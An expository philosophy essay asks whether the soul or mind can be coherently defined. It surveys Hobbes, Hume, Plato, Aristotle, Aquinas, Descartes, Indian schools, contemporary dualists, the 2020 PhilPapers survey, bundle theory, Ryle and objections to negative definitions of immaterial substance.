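# Can the Soul or Mind Be Coherently Defined, and What Would Make a Non-Physical Entity Real?

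## The questions and the terms they need

Many philosophical and religious traditions hold that a person has, or is, something non-physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003, revised 2025) traces the idea back to some of the earliest surviving texts. The Upanishads, the founding philosophical texts of India (c. 700–500 BCE), describe an imperishable soul that passes from one body to another. Plato argued that the soul outlives the body. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes gave the idea its standard modern form, in which the mind is a thing that thinks, the body is a thing that takes up space, and the mind could exist without the body. Philosophers call such views dualism. The main rival view is physicalism, or materialism, which holds that minds are ultimately physical.

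In this dispute, a soul is a non-physical thing that is a person or belongs to one, and that has the person's perceptions, emotions, beliefs and desires. Other writers have used the word differently. For Aristotle, the soul was the form of a living body.

Many critics have replied that the word has no clear meaning. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), divided empty names into new words that nobody has defined and compounds whose parts contradict each other. He put "incorporeal substance" in the second group, next to "round quadrangle". He wrote that if a man talked to him of immaterial substances, he would call the words "without meaning; that is to say, absurd" rather than say the man was in error.

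Hobbes's charge that "incorporeal substance" is meaningless rests on a rule that Stewart Duncan reconstructs in *Hobbes, Signification, and Insignificant Names*: if no S is P, then the compound name "P S" signifies nothing. The rule makes "round quadrangle" meaningless, because no quadrangle is round, but it also makes "winged horse" meaningless, although anyone can understand that phrase. To apply the rule to "incorporeal substance", Hobbes needs the premise that no substance is incorporeal, which dualists deny. He reached that premise by treating "substance" and "body" as two words for the same things, which they are only if materialism is true. Duncan concludes that the accusation of meaninglessness is closer to a rhetorical flourish than to an independent reason for materialism.

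In *Of the immateriality of the soul*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume made a more careful complaint against both those who held that perceptions belong to a material substance and those who held that they belong to an immaterial one. He wanted both sides to say first what they meant by "substance" and by "inhesion", the relation of a quality to the thing that has it. He found no answer for either mind or matter, and concluded that "we do not so much as understand the meaning of the question". In his essay on immortality, he called matter and spirit "at bottom equally unknown". His argument relies on his theory that every idea derives from an earlier impression, so a reader who rejects the theory can resist the conclusion. But the demand for a definition does not depend on that theory, and physicalists must answer it as much as dualists.

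### Five questions

Hobbes slid from "there are no such things" to "the words mean nothing". The slide is easy to make, because the complaint about the soul runs together at least five questions:

1. Is the word "soul" meaningful?
2. Is the description of a soul free of contradiction?
3. Could such a thing exist?
4. Does such a thing exist?
5. Are we justified in believing that it does?

The question of meaning comes first because the other questions depend on it. If someone says that flurbits exist but can't say anything about what a flurbit would be, listeners have nothing to believe or deny.

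The phrase "round square" has a meaning even though it contradicts itself. We can work out that no figure is both round and square because both words are clear. Hobbes's favorite example of meaningless speech is therefore a meaningful description that nothing could satisfy.

Something can be possible without existing. If "unicorn" simply means a horse with one horn, the description is consistent and such an animal could have evolved, but none did.

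Whether something exists is a separate question from whether anyone is justified in believing in it. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that an invisible medium, the ether, filled space and carried light, much as air carries sound. They had good reasons, because light behaved like a wave and every other wave they knew of travelled in something. Experiments failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and after Einstein's work of 1905 physicists came to do without it. The earlier physicists had been justified in believing in something that did not exist. Conversely, bacteria existed in the year 1000, when nobody had any grounds for believing in them.

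Consistency and possibility are harder to distinguish, since a round square is neither consistent nor possible. The usual example used to separate them is water without hydrogen. Nobody could find a contradiction in that phrase just by understanding English, and people used the word "water" for thousands of years without knowing about hydrogen. Yet many philosophers hold that if water is H2O, then nothing without hydrogen could be water. If they are right, a description can be consistent and still describe something impossible. This matters for the soul because one famous argument for dualism starts from the claim that a mind without a body is conceivable.

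The questions also differ in how much a critic would establish by being right. If the description of a soul contains a contradiction, souls are impossible and so do not exist. Showing that nobody has good evidence for souls is a much weaker result, because it leaves open whether there are any. Likewise, a dualist who answers the charge of contradiction has shown only that the description is consistent, which is also true of the description of a unicorn.

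### The main positions

*Substance dualism* is the view that minds and bodies are fundamentally different kinds of substance. *Property dualism* is the view that some mental properties are non-physical, whether or not there are also non-physical substances. A property dualist can hold that the brain alone does a person's thinking and that it has non-physical properties, such as what it is like to taste a lemon.

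Brie Gertler observes in *Dualism* that most contemporary philosophical arguments for dualism aim to show that the felt qualities of experience are non-physical, not that souls exist. Such an argument could refute physicalism without giving anyone a reason to believe in a soul.

"Property dualism" is also an ambiguous label. Some philosophers use it for the claim that words such as "hurricane" or "pain" cannot be translated into the vocabulary of physics. A physicalist can accept this claim about language, since each particular hurricane may still be nothing more than moving air and water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the claim "predicate dualism" to distinguish it from the view that the world contains two kinds of property.

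*Physicalism* is the view that everything concrete is physical, or that the physical necessitates it. The word "concrete" excludes numbers and other abstract objects, whose status is a separate dispute. Gertler explains necessitation with a metaphor in which God puts in place the basic physical entities, their properties and locations, and the laws that govern them. Nothing more is then needed for photosynthesis to occur or for the planets to keep their orbits. Physicalists hold that the same is true of minds. Property dualists reply that God would have had to do something more for anyone to experience the taste of lemon. Both sides rely on the word "physical", which is hard to define.

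Dualists also disagree about whether mental events cause physical ones. *Interactionism* is the view that mind and body each cause changes in the other. *Epiphenomenalism* is the view that physical events cause mental events, but mental events cause nothing physical. Suppose someone stubs a toe and shouts. Interactionists think the injury causes pain, which helps to cause the shout. Epiphenomenalists think the injury causes both the pain and, through the nerves and brain, the shout, but that the pain plays no part in causing the shout. Either view can be combined with either kind of dualism. Frank Jackson, for instance, defended non-physical properties in 1982 and treated the sensation of pain as a by-product of the brain state that causes the behaviour.

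### Two senses of "substance"

"Substance" is "a philosophical term of art" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2024), and its meaning in chemistry is a poor guide to its meaning in philosophy. Someone can believe in immaterial substances without believing in ghostly stuff. Philosophers have used the word in two main senses.

In the sense of independence, a substance is a thing that can exist by itself, unlike a property such as a smile, which cannot exist without a face. In the sense of persistence, a substance is a single thing that lasts through change, unlike a bundle, which is a succession of short-lived events with no lasting thing underlying them. Early Buddhist philosophers of the Abhidharma tradition and Hume both described the self as a bundle.

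The two senses of substance are logically separate, but Plato, Augustine and Descartes seem to have held that the mind is a substance in both, which is perhaps why they are easy to confuse. Martine Nida-Rümelin, a contemporary philosopher, defends a single immaterial subject of experience without claiming that it could exist on its own, and for that reason she prefers the name "subject-body dualism". Hume considered the definition of substance as "something which may exist by itself" and objected that it fits everything we can conceive. He argued that our perceptions are distinct from one another and from everything else, so we can conceive of each one existing alone. Since whatever we can clearly conceive may exist, each passing perception would be a substance. One can doubt the step from conceiving to existing, but if Hume is right, a twinge that lasts half a second is a substance in the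 sense of independence but not in the sense of persistence.

Hopes of an afterlife tend to involve both senses. A soul that survives the death of the body must be able to exist without the body. On the traditional picture, the same soul must also persist through death if the survivor is to be the person who died. Belief in an afterlife does not require this picture, since many Buddhist philosophers have believed in rebirth while holding that the self is a bundle.

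### Four kinds of definition

A critic who asks for a definition of the soul may be asking for any of several things.

A definition by essence states what a thing is. Water is H2O: anything that is H2O is water, and nothing else is.

A definition by pointing gives an example and leaves the learner to generalize from it. A parent points at an animal and says "dog", and after a few more examples the child can recognize dogs without any theory of what makes something a dog.

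A definition by procedure, or operational definition, gives the test that decides whether a word applies. For a school nurse, a child has a fever if the thermometer reads above 38 °C.

A definition by theoretical role identifies a thing as whatever does the job that a theory gives it. Suppose a householder with a damp ceiling has a theory that something is letting water through, that it gets worse when the upstairs shower runs, and that it started after the new tiles went in. "The leak" means whatever fits that theory, so the householder can use the word, and pay a plumber to look for the leak, without knowing whether it is a cracked pipe or a bad seal. Philosophers call the exact version of this method a Ramsey–Lewis definition, after Frank Ramsey and David Lewis. Many scientific terms work similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that hurricanes and infectious diseases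 do not all share one make-up, and are defined more by what they do than by what they consist of.

People who complain that nobody has defined the soul usually mean that nobody has identified its essence. But a word can be meaningful without that. People talked sensibly about water long before anyone knew its composition, because they could point to samples and knew what water did. It is less clear whether "soul" can be defined by pointing, by a test or by a role, and each method has a problem. A person can try to point inward, at whatever is having this experience, but this does not settle whether the thing is a soul or a brain. A test requires agreement on what result would count as finding a soul. A role, such as "whatever does a person's thinking", leaves open what fills it, which might turn out to be nervous tissue.

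### What philosophers believe

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 22 percent of professional philosophers accept or lean toward dualism, against 51 percent for materialism and 8 percent for panpsychism, the view that mind is present in the basic constituents of matter. The figures come from a survey that Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, describe in detail. It ran online in October and November 2020. The question was "Consciousness: dualism, eliminativism, functionalism, identity theory, or panpsychism?", and PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give these answers:

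| Answer | What the view holds | Accept or lean toward |
|---|---|---|
| Dualism | Consciousness is something over and above the physical | 22.0% |
| Eliminativism | There is no such thing as consciousness, as people ordinarily conceive it | 4.5% |
| Functionalism | A conscious state is a state with a certain causal role | 33.0% |
| Identity theory | Conscious states are brain states | 13.3% |
| Panpsychism | Mind is present in the basic constituents of matter | 7.5% |

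"Materialism" was not one of the options, but the 51 percent figure matches the sum of eliminativism, functionalism and identity theory. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so the sum may count some people twice; 45 percent chose one of the three and nothing else. Functionalism also fits poorly in the group, because a causal role does not by itself require something physical to fill it. Still, a more direct question put to every respondent supports the general picture, with 52 percent favoring physicalism about the mind and 32 percent favoring non-physicalism.

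Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, nearly all in departments in English-speaking countries or with publications in English, and 1,785 completed the survey. The consciousness question went to a random sixth of those respondents and to others who volunteered for extra questions, and 1,020 people gave an answer that counted. Bourget and Chalmers warn of selection bias at both stages. They also decline to treat the results as a guide to the truth, since it is unclear whether philosophers' opinions tend to converge on it.

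The 22 percent who chose "dualism" is not a measure of belief in souls, because the survey didn't ask about souls. A philosopher who believes in an immortal soul and one who believes only that the taste of lemon is a non-physical property of the brain would both have chosen that answer. Some respondents found no answer that suited them. Bourget and Chalmers concede in *Editors' thoughts* that the options often overlapped and left out some views. On the consciousness question, twelve people wrote in "hylomorphism", the Aristotelian doctrine that a living thing is matter organized by a form.

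## What "soul" and "mind" have been taken to mean

Hylomorphists and followers of Descartes both believe in souls, but they mean different things by the word. Plato and Descartes used "soul" for the thing that thinks, while Aristotle used it for whatever makes a living body different from a corpse.

### Plato's separable soul

In Plato's *Phaedo* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1914), Socrates spends his last hours arguing that the soul outlives the body. He defines death as the separation of the two, after which each "exists alone by itself". He later describes the soul as invisible, unchanging and fit by nature to rule the body. He reasons that composite things break apart and that the soul resembles things that never change, so it is probably not composite.

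Socrates complicates this account in two ways. He says that a soul too fond of food, drink and sex takes on something bodily and becomes heavy and visible, and that this is why people see ghosts near tombs. He also wavers on whether the soul is the person. He gets his friends to agree that "we" have two parts, body and soul, but he expects that he will soon be with the gods while his body lies in Athens.

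Socrates' friend Simmias offers a rival definition. The tuning of a lyre is also invisible and incorporeal, but it ends when someone breaks the strings. Perhaps the soul is a tuning of the hot, cold, moist and dry elements in the body, in which case it would be the first thing to perish at death. Socrates calls this a fair objection and replies, in part, that the soul existed before the body, as Simmias had already granted, whereas no tuning exists before its lyre. A reader who doubts that souls exist before birth can still agree with Simmias that something can be incorporeal and yet unable to survive on its own.

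### The soul as form: Aristotle and Aquinas

Aristotle, in *On the Soul*, defined the soul as "the first grade of actuality of a natural organized body". "Organized" means equipped with organs. The first grade of actuality is having an ability, and the second is using it. Lecture notes from Boise State University, *De Anima* (2021), illustrate the difference with an axe, which can chop even when nobody is chopping with it. The soul belongs to the first grade because a sleeping animal is still alive.

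This is hylomorphism, from the Greek words for matter and form. "Form" here does not mean outline, according to notes from the University of Washington. A statue's eye may have the right outline, but Aristotle held that it is an eye in name only, because it cannot see. He wrote that if an eye were an animal, sight would be its soul.

On this definition plants have souls, since they feed and grow. Animals can also perceive and desire, and human beings can think as well. Aristotle compared "soul" to "figure" in geometry. A definition of figure that fits both triangles and squares is possible but uninformative, and he thought it better to ask what the soul of a plant, an animal or a human being is.

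Aristotle thought we need not ask whether soul and body are one, just as we don't ask whether wax and the shape stamped into it are one. Stephen Menn, in *Aristotle's Definition of Soul and the Programme of the De Anima*, says the theory is popular now because it seems to offer a middle way between materialism and dualism. Aristotle concluded that the soul cannot exist without the body, "or at any rate that certain parts of it" cannot, but he suspected that the intellect was an exception.

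In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas argued in *Summa Theologiae* that the human soul is the form of the body but also exists in its own right. He reasoned that the intellect can know every kind of body, and that whatever knows certain things cannot have them in its own nature. As an analogy, he gave a sick man who finds everything bitter because his tongue is coated with bitter humor. He concluded that the intellect cannot be a body or work through a bodily organ, and that what acts without the body must exist in its own right. The analogy is weak support for so general a rule, since a metal detector contains metal and still detects it.

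Aquinas thought the soul was a particular thing but not a complete one. He compared it to a hand, which is also part of a human being, and so denied that the soul alone is a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote in a commentary on Paul's letters that "my soul is not me", and scholars disagree about what that implies for life after death.

Hylomorphists still disagree on this point. David Oderberg, in *Hylemorphic Dualism*, a contemporary defence of the theory, holds that a person can exist without a body by means of the soul, provided the person once had a body. He also explains that a form is part of a tree in the sense that it makes the tree the kind of thing it is, which is different from the way a branch is part of the tree.

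### Descartes's thinking thing

In the second of his *Meditations on First Philosophy*, Descartes listed the activities he had once attributed to his soul: being nourished, walking, perceiving and thinking. He then supposed that he had no body. Without one he could not eat, walk or perceive through sense organs, so only thinking remained. He concluded that he was, strictly speaking, "only a thinking thing", meaning a thing that doubts, understands, affirms, denies, wills, refuses, imagines and perceives. On this account plants have no soul, because they do not think.

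In *Reasons Which Establish the Existence of God*, part of his reply to the second set of objections to the *Meditations*, Descartes formally defined thought as everything in us of which we are immediately conscious. He defined a substance as whatever a property resides in, and a mind as "the substance in which thought immediately resides". He preferred the Latin word *mens* (mind) to *anima* (soul) because people often used *anima* for something bodily. He was right about the usage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Epicurus thought the soul was a collection of atoms, and the early Christian writer Tertullian also thought it was in some sense material.

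Descartes's definition of mind does not require the mind to be immaterial. He deferred the question of whether mind and body are one substance or two, and tried to answer it with a separate argument that each could exist without the other. A physicalist who believes that the brain thinks can therefore accept the definition and conclude that the mind is the brain.

### The Nyaya and Samkhya selves

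Two classical Indian schools, Nyaya and Samkhya, both held that immaterial souls exist but disagreed about what souls do. Gautama, the founder of Nyaya, named six characteristics of the self: desire, aversion, volition, pleasure, pain and cognition (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Personhood in Classical Indian Philosophy*). According to Mrinalkanti Gangopadhyaya's *Nyaya philosophy* (1967), to define something in this tradition is to state a characteristic from which one can infer that it differs from everything else. Gautama's list therefore serves both as a definition of the self and as evidence that it exists, because wherever there is desire there must be a self that has it.

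Nyaya philosophers hold that the self is a permanent immaterial substance whose qualities include cognition and desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Emotion in Classical Indian Philosophy*. The self has these qualities only while it is in contact with a body, senses and an inner instrument called *manas*, often translated as "mind". On its own it cannot know or start anything. *Outlines of Indian Philosophy* adds that in final liberation the self gives up knowledge, desire, volition, pleasure and pain, a condition that Nyaya philosophers compared to deep sleep. A liberated self therefore shows none of the six characteristics. They identify the selves we encounter, but leave unclear what a self is like without those characteristics.

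Samkhya philosophers separated consciousness from matter, rather than mind from body, as Closer To Truth's *Sāṃkhya's Pure Witness and the Material Mind* explains. They counted the intellect and the sense of being someone as matter. The consciousness that remains is the *purusha*. *Yoga-sutras (Ancient and Modern Interpretations)* follows the school's main text in describing it as a "pure witness" that is solitary, neutral and inactive. That text also compares soul and matter to a lame man riding on the shoulders of a blind man. The comparison is awkward because the lame man gives directions, which a pure witness cannot do.

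Both schools held that an immaterial soul has a place in space. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they thought each soul pervades the whole cosmos, while Jain philosophers thought a soul ordinarily fills its body as lamplight fills a room.

### Current definitions

Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher of religion, holds that a human being on earth has a body and a soul, and that the soul is an immaterial subject of mental properties. He thinks a person can exist without the body but not without the soul. He uses "substance" very broadly, defining it in 2019 as "a component of the world", whether a particular object or a collection of objects. A chair is a substance by this definition, so calling the soul a substance does not commit him to a featureless core underneath its properties.

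Stewart Goetz, in *Soul-Body Dualism and Science*, likewise treats the soul as the subject of mental capacities. He borrows C. S. Lewis's definition: "A soul is that which can say I am". This definition points to whatever says "I am", so it leaves open whether that thing is a soul or an animal with a brain.

E. J. Lowe, a British metaphysician, believed that a normal human being involves two substances, a body and a person. He defined a substance as something whose identity does not depend on the identity of anything else. Which grin a grin is depends on whose face it is on, but Lowe thought that a person does not depend on anything else in that way. He rejected Descartes's claim that thought alone defines the person, and held that a person also has a height and a weight. He thought a person is distinct from the body somewhat as a statue is distinct from its bronze, since the bronze survives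 melting and the statue does not.

Brandon Rickabaugh and J. P. Moreland tried to state what substance dualists have in common. In a text that Biola University adapted from their book *The Substance of Consciousness* (2023), they give four theses of "mere substance dualism":

1. An embodied human person consists of a soul together with a body, however the two are combined.
2. Souls are substances, and they are not material.
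3. Bodies are wholly or partly physical.
4. The person can in principle exist without the body.

They offer this as the broadest form of substance dualism, but the fourth thesis excludes several philosophers one might expect the definition to cover. Nida-Rümelin's subject-body dualism does not include that thesis, and Lowe did not claim it of persons. Aquinas thought the soul could exist without the body, but on one reading of his statement "my soul is not me", the person does not exist again until the resurrection.

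### Four questions about each definition

The table compares the nine definitions.

| Definition | Is it immaterial? | Is it a thing? | Can it exist without a body? | Is it the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plato | Yes, though an impure soul takes on something bodily | Yes | Yes | Usually, though he also calls it one of our two parts |
| Aristotle | It is the form of a body, and not itself a body | Only in the sense in which a form is a substance | No, except perhaps the intellect | No |
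| Aquinas | Yes | Yes, but an incomplete one, like a hand | Yes | No |
| Descartes | Yes, by argument and not by definition | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the Second Meditation |
| Nyaya | Yes | Yes | Yes, but without knowledge or desire | It is the person's essence |
| Samkhya | Yes | Yes, one that consists of awareness | Yes, after liberation | It is the person's essence |
| Swinburne | Yes | Yes | Yes | It is the person's essential part |
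| Lowe | It is distinct from the body, but not purely mental | Yes | He did not claim so | Yes |
| Rickabaugh and Moreland | Yes | Yes | Yes | They leave this open |

Most of the entries under "immaterial" tell us what the soul is not, a complaint that needs a discussion of its own.

Because definitions of the soul differ, an objection can refute one without refuting another. The psychologist Julien Mussolino argues in *The Soul Fallacy* that the soul is a scientific hypothesis and that there is no credible evidence for it. An essay in Public Discourse replies that he considers only a soul that is an independent entity joined to the body, and that his criticism therefore doesn't apply to Aristotle or Aquinas. This is correct for Aristotle, who took the soul to be the capacities that make a living thing alive, so nobody could discover that a living dog lacks one. But the essay also says that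 Aquinas believed the human soul to be "really separable from the body", and evidence that thinking depends entirely on the brain would count against that. Mussolino's argument isn't at fault for failing to refute Aristotle, since his target was the belief that souls can leave bodies.

Evidence about the brain also affects some dualists more than others. A full neuroscientific explanation of how people reason, remember and decide would be a problem for Descartes, who assigned those activities to the soul. A Samkhya philosopher already believed that the intellect was material, and would need to defend only the claim that awareness is something more. Objections to a life force affect Descartes less. If chemistry explains growth and digestion, there is less for a plant soul to explain, but Descartes had already stopped attributing nutrition to the soul.

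### What makes something mental

Modern discussions are more often about minds than souls. Both sides of the debate over whether the mind is physical need a way to identify mental things that does not already settle the question. Philosophers have proposed three main marks of the mental: consciousness, being about something, and privileged access.

Descartes defines thought by consciousness, so a state counts as mental only if the person is conscious of it. This fits a toothache well, but it doesn't fit most beliefs. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, although nothing is going through her mind. Descartes could say that while asleep she is only ready to think of Paris, but then hardly anything a person knows or wants at a given moment is mental.

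Nyaya philosophers rejected the idea that we are immediately conscious of all our waking thoughts. Closer To Truth's *Nyāya's Contingent Consciousness of the Enduring Self* reports their view that a cognition reveals its object but not itself, and that a person needs a further cognition to know they are having the first. On this view, someone can see a pot before being aware of seeing it.

Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century philosopher and psychologist, proposed that mental phenomena are directed at something. Philosophers call this directedness intentionality, a technical term unrelated to doing things on purpose. The sleeping woman's belief counts as mental by this definition because it is about Paris. Moods are harder to classify, because people sometimes wake up gloomy without being gloomy about anything. One can reply that such a mood is about the world as a whole, but then it is hard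 to see what would count as a mood about nothing. Goetz makes directedness the mark of the mental and classes pleasure and pain separately, as "qualitative" states that are psychological without being mental. This preserves the definition but implies that a headache is not mental.

The test may also be too broad, since a road map is about roads. The usual reply is that a map is about roads only because people use it that way, whereas a belief is about its object without needing to be interpreted. Dualists and physicalists disagree about whether a physical thing could be about something without needing interpretation.

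Privileged access means that people know their own minds in a way that nobody else can. Descartes noticed that he might be dreaming when he seemed to see a light, but he could not be wrong that he seemed to see one. Other people have to work out what he sees from what he says and does. States that people hide from themselves are difficult cases for defining the mind this way. A jealous man may sincerely deny that he is jealous when his friends have known it for months. Some states that are not mental are difficult cases too, because a person can usually tell without looking that his legs are crossed.

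One can combine the tests and call a state mental if it is conscious or about something. This covers both a sleeping person's beliefs and a gloomy mood, but it does not explain why the two belong to one kind, and they may not. An argument that the felt quality of experience is non-physical applies to the mood but not obviously to the beliefs, so dualists could be right about one and physicalists about the other. Oderberg thinks dividing the mind this way is a serious mistake. He argues that reasoning also has a felt quality, and that doing algebra feels different from doing calculus. This may be true of conscious reasoning, but it does not show that a sleeping person's beliefs have a felt quality.

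### The bundle theory and the need for a subject

Descartes assumed that a thought must belong to something, because a property cannot be a property of nothing. Hume and the early Buddhists denied that any such owner exists.

Hume reported that when he looked into himself he always found particular perceptions, such as heat or cold, love or hatred, and never a self apart from them. He concluded that a mind is a bundle of perceptions, connected by resemblance and by cause and effect. Goetz reports the opposite, that we seem to be directly aware of ourselves as simple substances. When two people disagree about what they find by looking inward, more looking is unlikely to help, so they have to rely on argument.

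Buddhist philosophers arrived at a similar view much earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind in Indian Buddhist Philosophy* (2009) describes their doctrine of not-self as the view that human beings are reducible to physical and psychological constituents and processes. In a well-known dialogue, the monk Nagasena asks King Milinda whether his chariot is the axle, the wheels or the frame. Nagasena's point is that the chariot is none of these, nor something separate from them, but "chariot" is still a useful word, and he says the same of his own name.

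Someone can deny the self without being a physicalist. The philosophers of the Abhidharma tradition denied the self but divided the momentary events that make up a person into mental and physical kinds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as a form of dualism.

John Foster, a British dualist, replied to Hume in *The Immaterial Self* (1991). He argued that Hume had looked for the self in the wrong way, as though it were one more item to be found alongside heat and cold. For Foster, a pain is a state that someone is in, not an object they come across, and to be aware of it from the inside is already to be aware of oneself as being in pain. If so, there cannot be a pain without someone who feels it, just as there cannot be a dive without a diver.

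Lowe's reply concerned what makes one experience distinct from another. If two people have exactly similar headaches at the same moment, the natural explanation of why there are two headaches is that each belongs to a different person. But then we need to know which person is which before we can tell the headaches apart, so a bundle theorist who tries to build the two people out of their headaches is reasoning in a circle.

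A bundle theorist can answer that the headaches have different causes, since each comes from a different brain. This blocks Lowe's argument only if a headache could have existed outside the bundle it is in, and many people, like Foster, find it hard to conceive of a headache that nobody has. Even so, neither reply shows that there are souls. If every experience needs a subject, the subject might be a human animal or its brain. The subject might also be short-lived, since one that lasted three seconds could have a three-second pain.

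### Ryle's category mistake

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle objected to the question itself. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he attacked what he called the "official doctrine", Descartes's view that a person is a body together with a hidden inner thing. Ryle called this the dogma of the ghost in the machine and said it rests on a category mistake. His best-known example is a visitor to Oxford who is shown the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The visitor mistakes the university for another building, when it is the way the buildings and people he has already seen are organized.

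Ryle thought that talk of minds was similar. In his view, calling someone intelligent or vain describes how that person acts and is disposed to act, not private inner events behind the actions. Someone who has watched a chess player think ahead, set traps and learn from mistakes has not missed a further thing called her mind.

The objection has much less force against Aristotle than against Descartes, because Aristotle didn't think of the soul as an extra part. He thought it was related to the body as the power of sight is to the eye. Someone who examined an eye and then asked to see its sight would be making the visitor's mistake.

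Ryle's charge against Descartes depends on whether his account fits everything mental. We can tell that the visitor is confused because we already know what a university is. Descartes and Ryle disagree about whether minds are like universities in this way, so the example illustrates Ryle's view without proving it. His account is plausible for vanity and for knowing French. It is much less plausible for pain, because a man with a toothache can lie still and say nothing, and what he feels does not seem to be only a tendency to groan.

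Ryle did not think his argument supported materialism. He held that asking whether minds are really matter repeats the same mistake, because the question also treats "mind" as the name of a thing and asks what that thing is made of. Physicalists who identify the mind with the brain therefore have to answer his argument too.

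## Whether an immaterial substance can be described positively

Ryle thought it was a mistake to ask what a mind is made of. Other critics think the question is fair and that dualists cannot answer it. Moreland (2013), in *A conceptualist argument for a spiritual substantial soul*, quotes the philosopher Colin McGinn, who complained that people describe immaterial substance "purely negatively", as a substance that is not material. The complaint amounts to a short argument:

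1. To call a soul immaterial is to say only what it is not.
2. To define a thing, one must say what it is.
3. So nobody defines the soul by calling it an immaterial substance.

### Negative definitions that work

There are exceptions to the rule that a definition must describe what a thing is. An irrational number is a real number that cannot be written as a fraction of two integers, and mathematicians accept this definition without adding a positive description. An invertebrate is an animal without a backbone. These definitions work because we already know what numbers and animals are, and the negative part only has to separate some of them from the rest. Even so, a person who knows only that octopuses, beetles and jellyfish are invertebrates knows very little about them.

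"Substance" helps much less than "animal". Moreland points out that the number two is immaterial and someone could intelligibly regard it as a substance, but it is not a soul. He also considers the suggestion that "spirit" and "matter" are a pair like "true" and "false", so that we can understand one as the absence of the other. He accepts this for words such as "unreal" and "evil", which he takes to stand for mere absences. But dualists believe that spirits exist, and he thinks anything that exists must have positive features. He compares this to defining "male" as "non-female human being", which might pick out the right people but would not explain what it is to be male.

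The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who defines a soul only as an immaterial substance, but few dualists do. Descartes includes thought in his definition of mind, and Joshua Hoffman and Gary Rosenkrantz, whom Moreland quotes, define a soul as "an unlocated substance which is capable of consciousness". The capacity for consciousness is a positive and familiar feature.

A critic can reply that this describes what a soul does, not what it is. A reader of the website AskPhilosophers, responding to a definition of this kind, asked which intrinsic feature of a soul explains its capacity for consciousness. The philosopher Stairs (2013) replied that "soul" is a place-holder for something unknown that may well not exist. He thought the definition only spelled out what people mean by the word, and he doubted that it made sense to ask about the internal structure of something immaterial.

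If Stairs is right, the definition gives the word a meaning but leaves the nature of the thing an open question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts dualists' answers into three groups. Some hold that the soul is a special stuff, some that its nature is consciousness, and some that its nature cannot be analyzed.

### A special stuff

McGinn suspected that people who talk about immaterial substance are really picturing a very thin kind of matter, like a ghost's body, that a hand could pass through. But that would not make it immaterial, since neutrinos pass through hands, and through the whole Earth, and physicists count them as physical particles. If researchers found a thin stuff that left the body at death, they would probably count it as physical too.

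In *Immaterial Substance*, an essay on his website, McGinn proposes that if electrical fields count as substance, then the mind is an immaterial substance, because electricity does not work like a mechanism of colliding parts. A physicalist could agree with most of this, since electrical fields are part of physics.

It is also unclear why an immaterial stuff would think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if the stuff has a structure apart from its mental properties, its consciousness is as mysterious as a brain's. A dualist can answer that the stuff is fundamentally mental, and for that reason not physical. This explains why it isn't an unusual kind of matter, but it makes mentality the stuff's basic nature. Talk of stuff then adds little to the view that the soul's nature is consciousness.

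Critics sometimes attribute the stuff account to Descartes. Crane (2003), in *Mental Substances*, cites Frank Jackson's suggestion that, for Descartes, thoughts might be made of ectoplasm. Crane replies that Descartes did not use "substance" to mean stuff, and held that a mind has no parts and is not made of anything.

### Consciousness and dreamless sleep

For Descartes, the mind's nature is simply to think, where thinking includes every conscious state. *Substance Dualism Fortified* (Nathan, 2011) quotes him as writing that we should consider thought as "nothing else than thinking substance itself". If so, the mind has no further nature hidden behind its thinking, and anyone who has ever been conscious has some idea of what a mind is.

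Descartes described the mind positively, as a thing that thinks, but he needed a further assumption to conclude that it is immaterial. According to Lowe (2012), he assumed that each kind of substance has only one principal attribute, and that all its states are forms of that attribute. For minds the attribute is thought, and for bodies it is extension, or taking up space. On this assumption, a thing whose nature is to think cannot also take up space. Without it, one thing could do both, as Lowe believed persons do.

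The better-known difficulty is sleep. If a soul is conscious by its nature, it cannot exist without being conscious. Yet people seem to be unconscious for part of every night and throughout some surgical operations. Dualists have given four replies.

Descartes thought that we always dream when we sleep and forget most of our dreams. The English philosopher John Locke, writing a generation later, replied that one might as well claim that a man is always hungry but does not always feel it. Descartes's claim is not absurd, because people do forget dreams, but forgotten dreams are no evidence that dreaming never stops. The main reason to believe the claim is that his theory requires it.

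Swinburne accepts that the soul may stop existing and start again, and he sees no contradiction in a substance beginning to exist more than once. Ordinary examples of interrupted existence don't help him much. When a watchmaker takes a watch apart and rebuilds it, the parts still exist in the meantime. A soul without parts would leave nothing behind, so it is hard to say why the later soul is the original and not a replacement.

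A dualist could accept that a new soul replaces the old one after each break in consciousness, so that a person is a series of souls. If someone loses consciousness in sleep every night, each of their souls would usually last less than a day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that treating a person as a series of souls moves the dualist toward the bundle theory.

Howard Robinson, a contemporary dualist, suggests that the self has its own time-order. A film can cut from a character falling asleep to the same character at breakfast, and the audience experiences no gap. Similarly, the self might be continuously conscious in its own time while absent from parts of ours. The suggestion is consistent with everything we observe, but it explains the soul using a second kind of time that is at least as hard to understand as the soul itself.

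All four replies try to preserve the claim that a soul is always conscious while it exists. Many dualists weaken that claim instead. Moreland defines a spirit by actual or potential mental properties, so a sleeping soul needs only the capacity to be conscious. This solves the problem of sleep, but it brings back the reader's question to Stairs about what gives a soul that capacity. Sugar in a packet can dissolve because of its molecular structure. What does a soul have, while unconscious, that makes it able to wake up? Moreland himself thinks it reasonable to hold that nothing can have potential properties without actual ones, although he admits that he has no conclusive argument for this.

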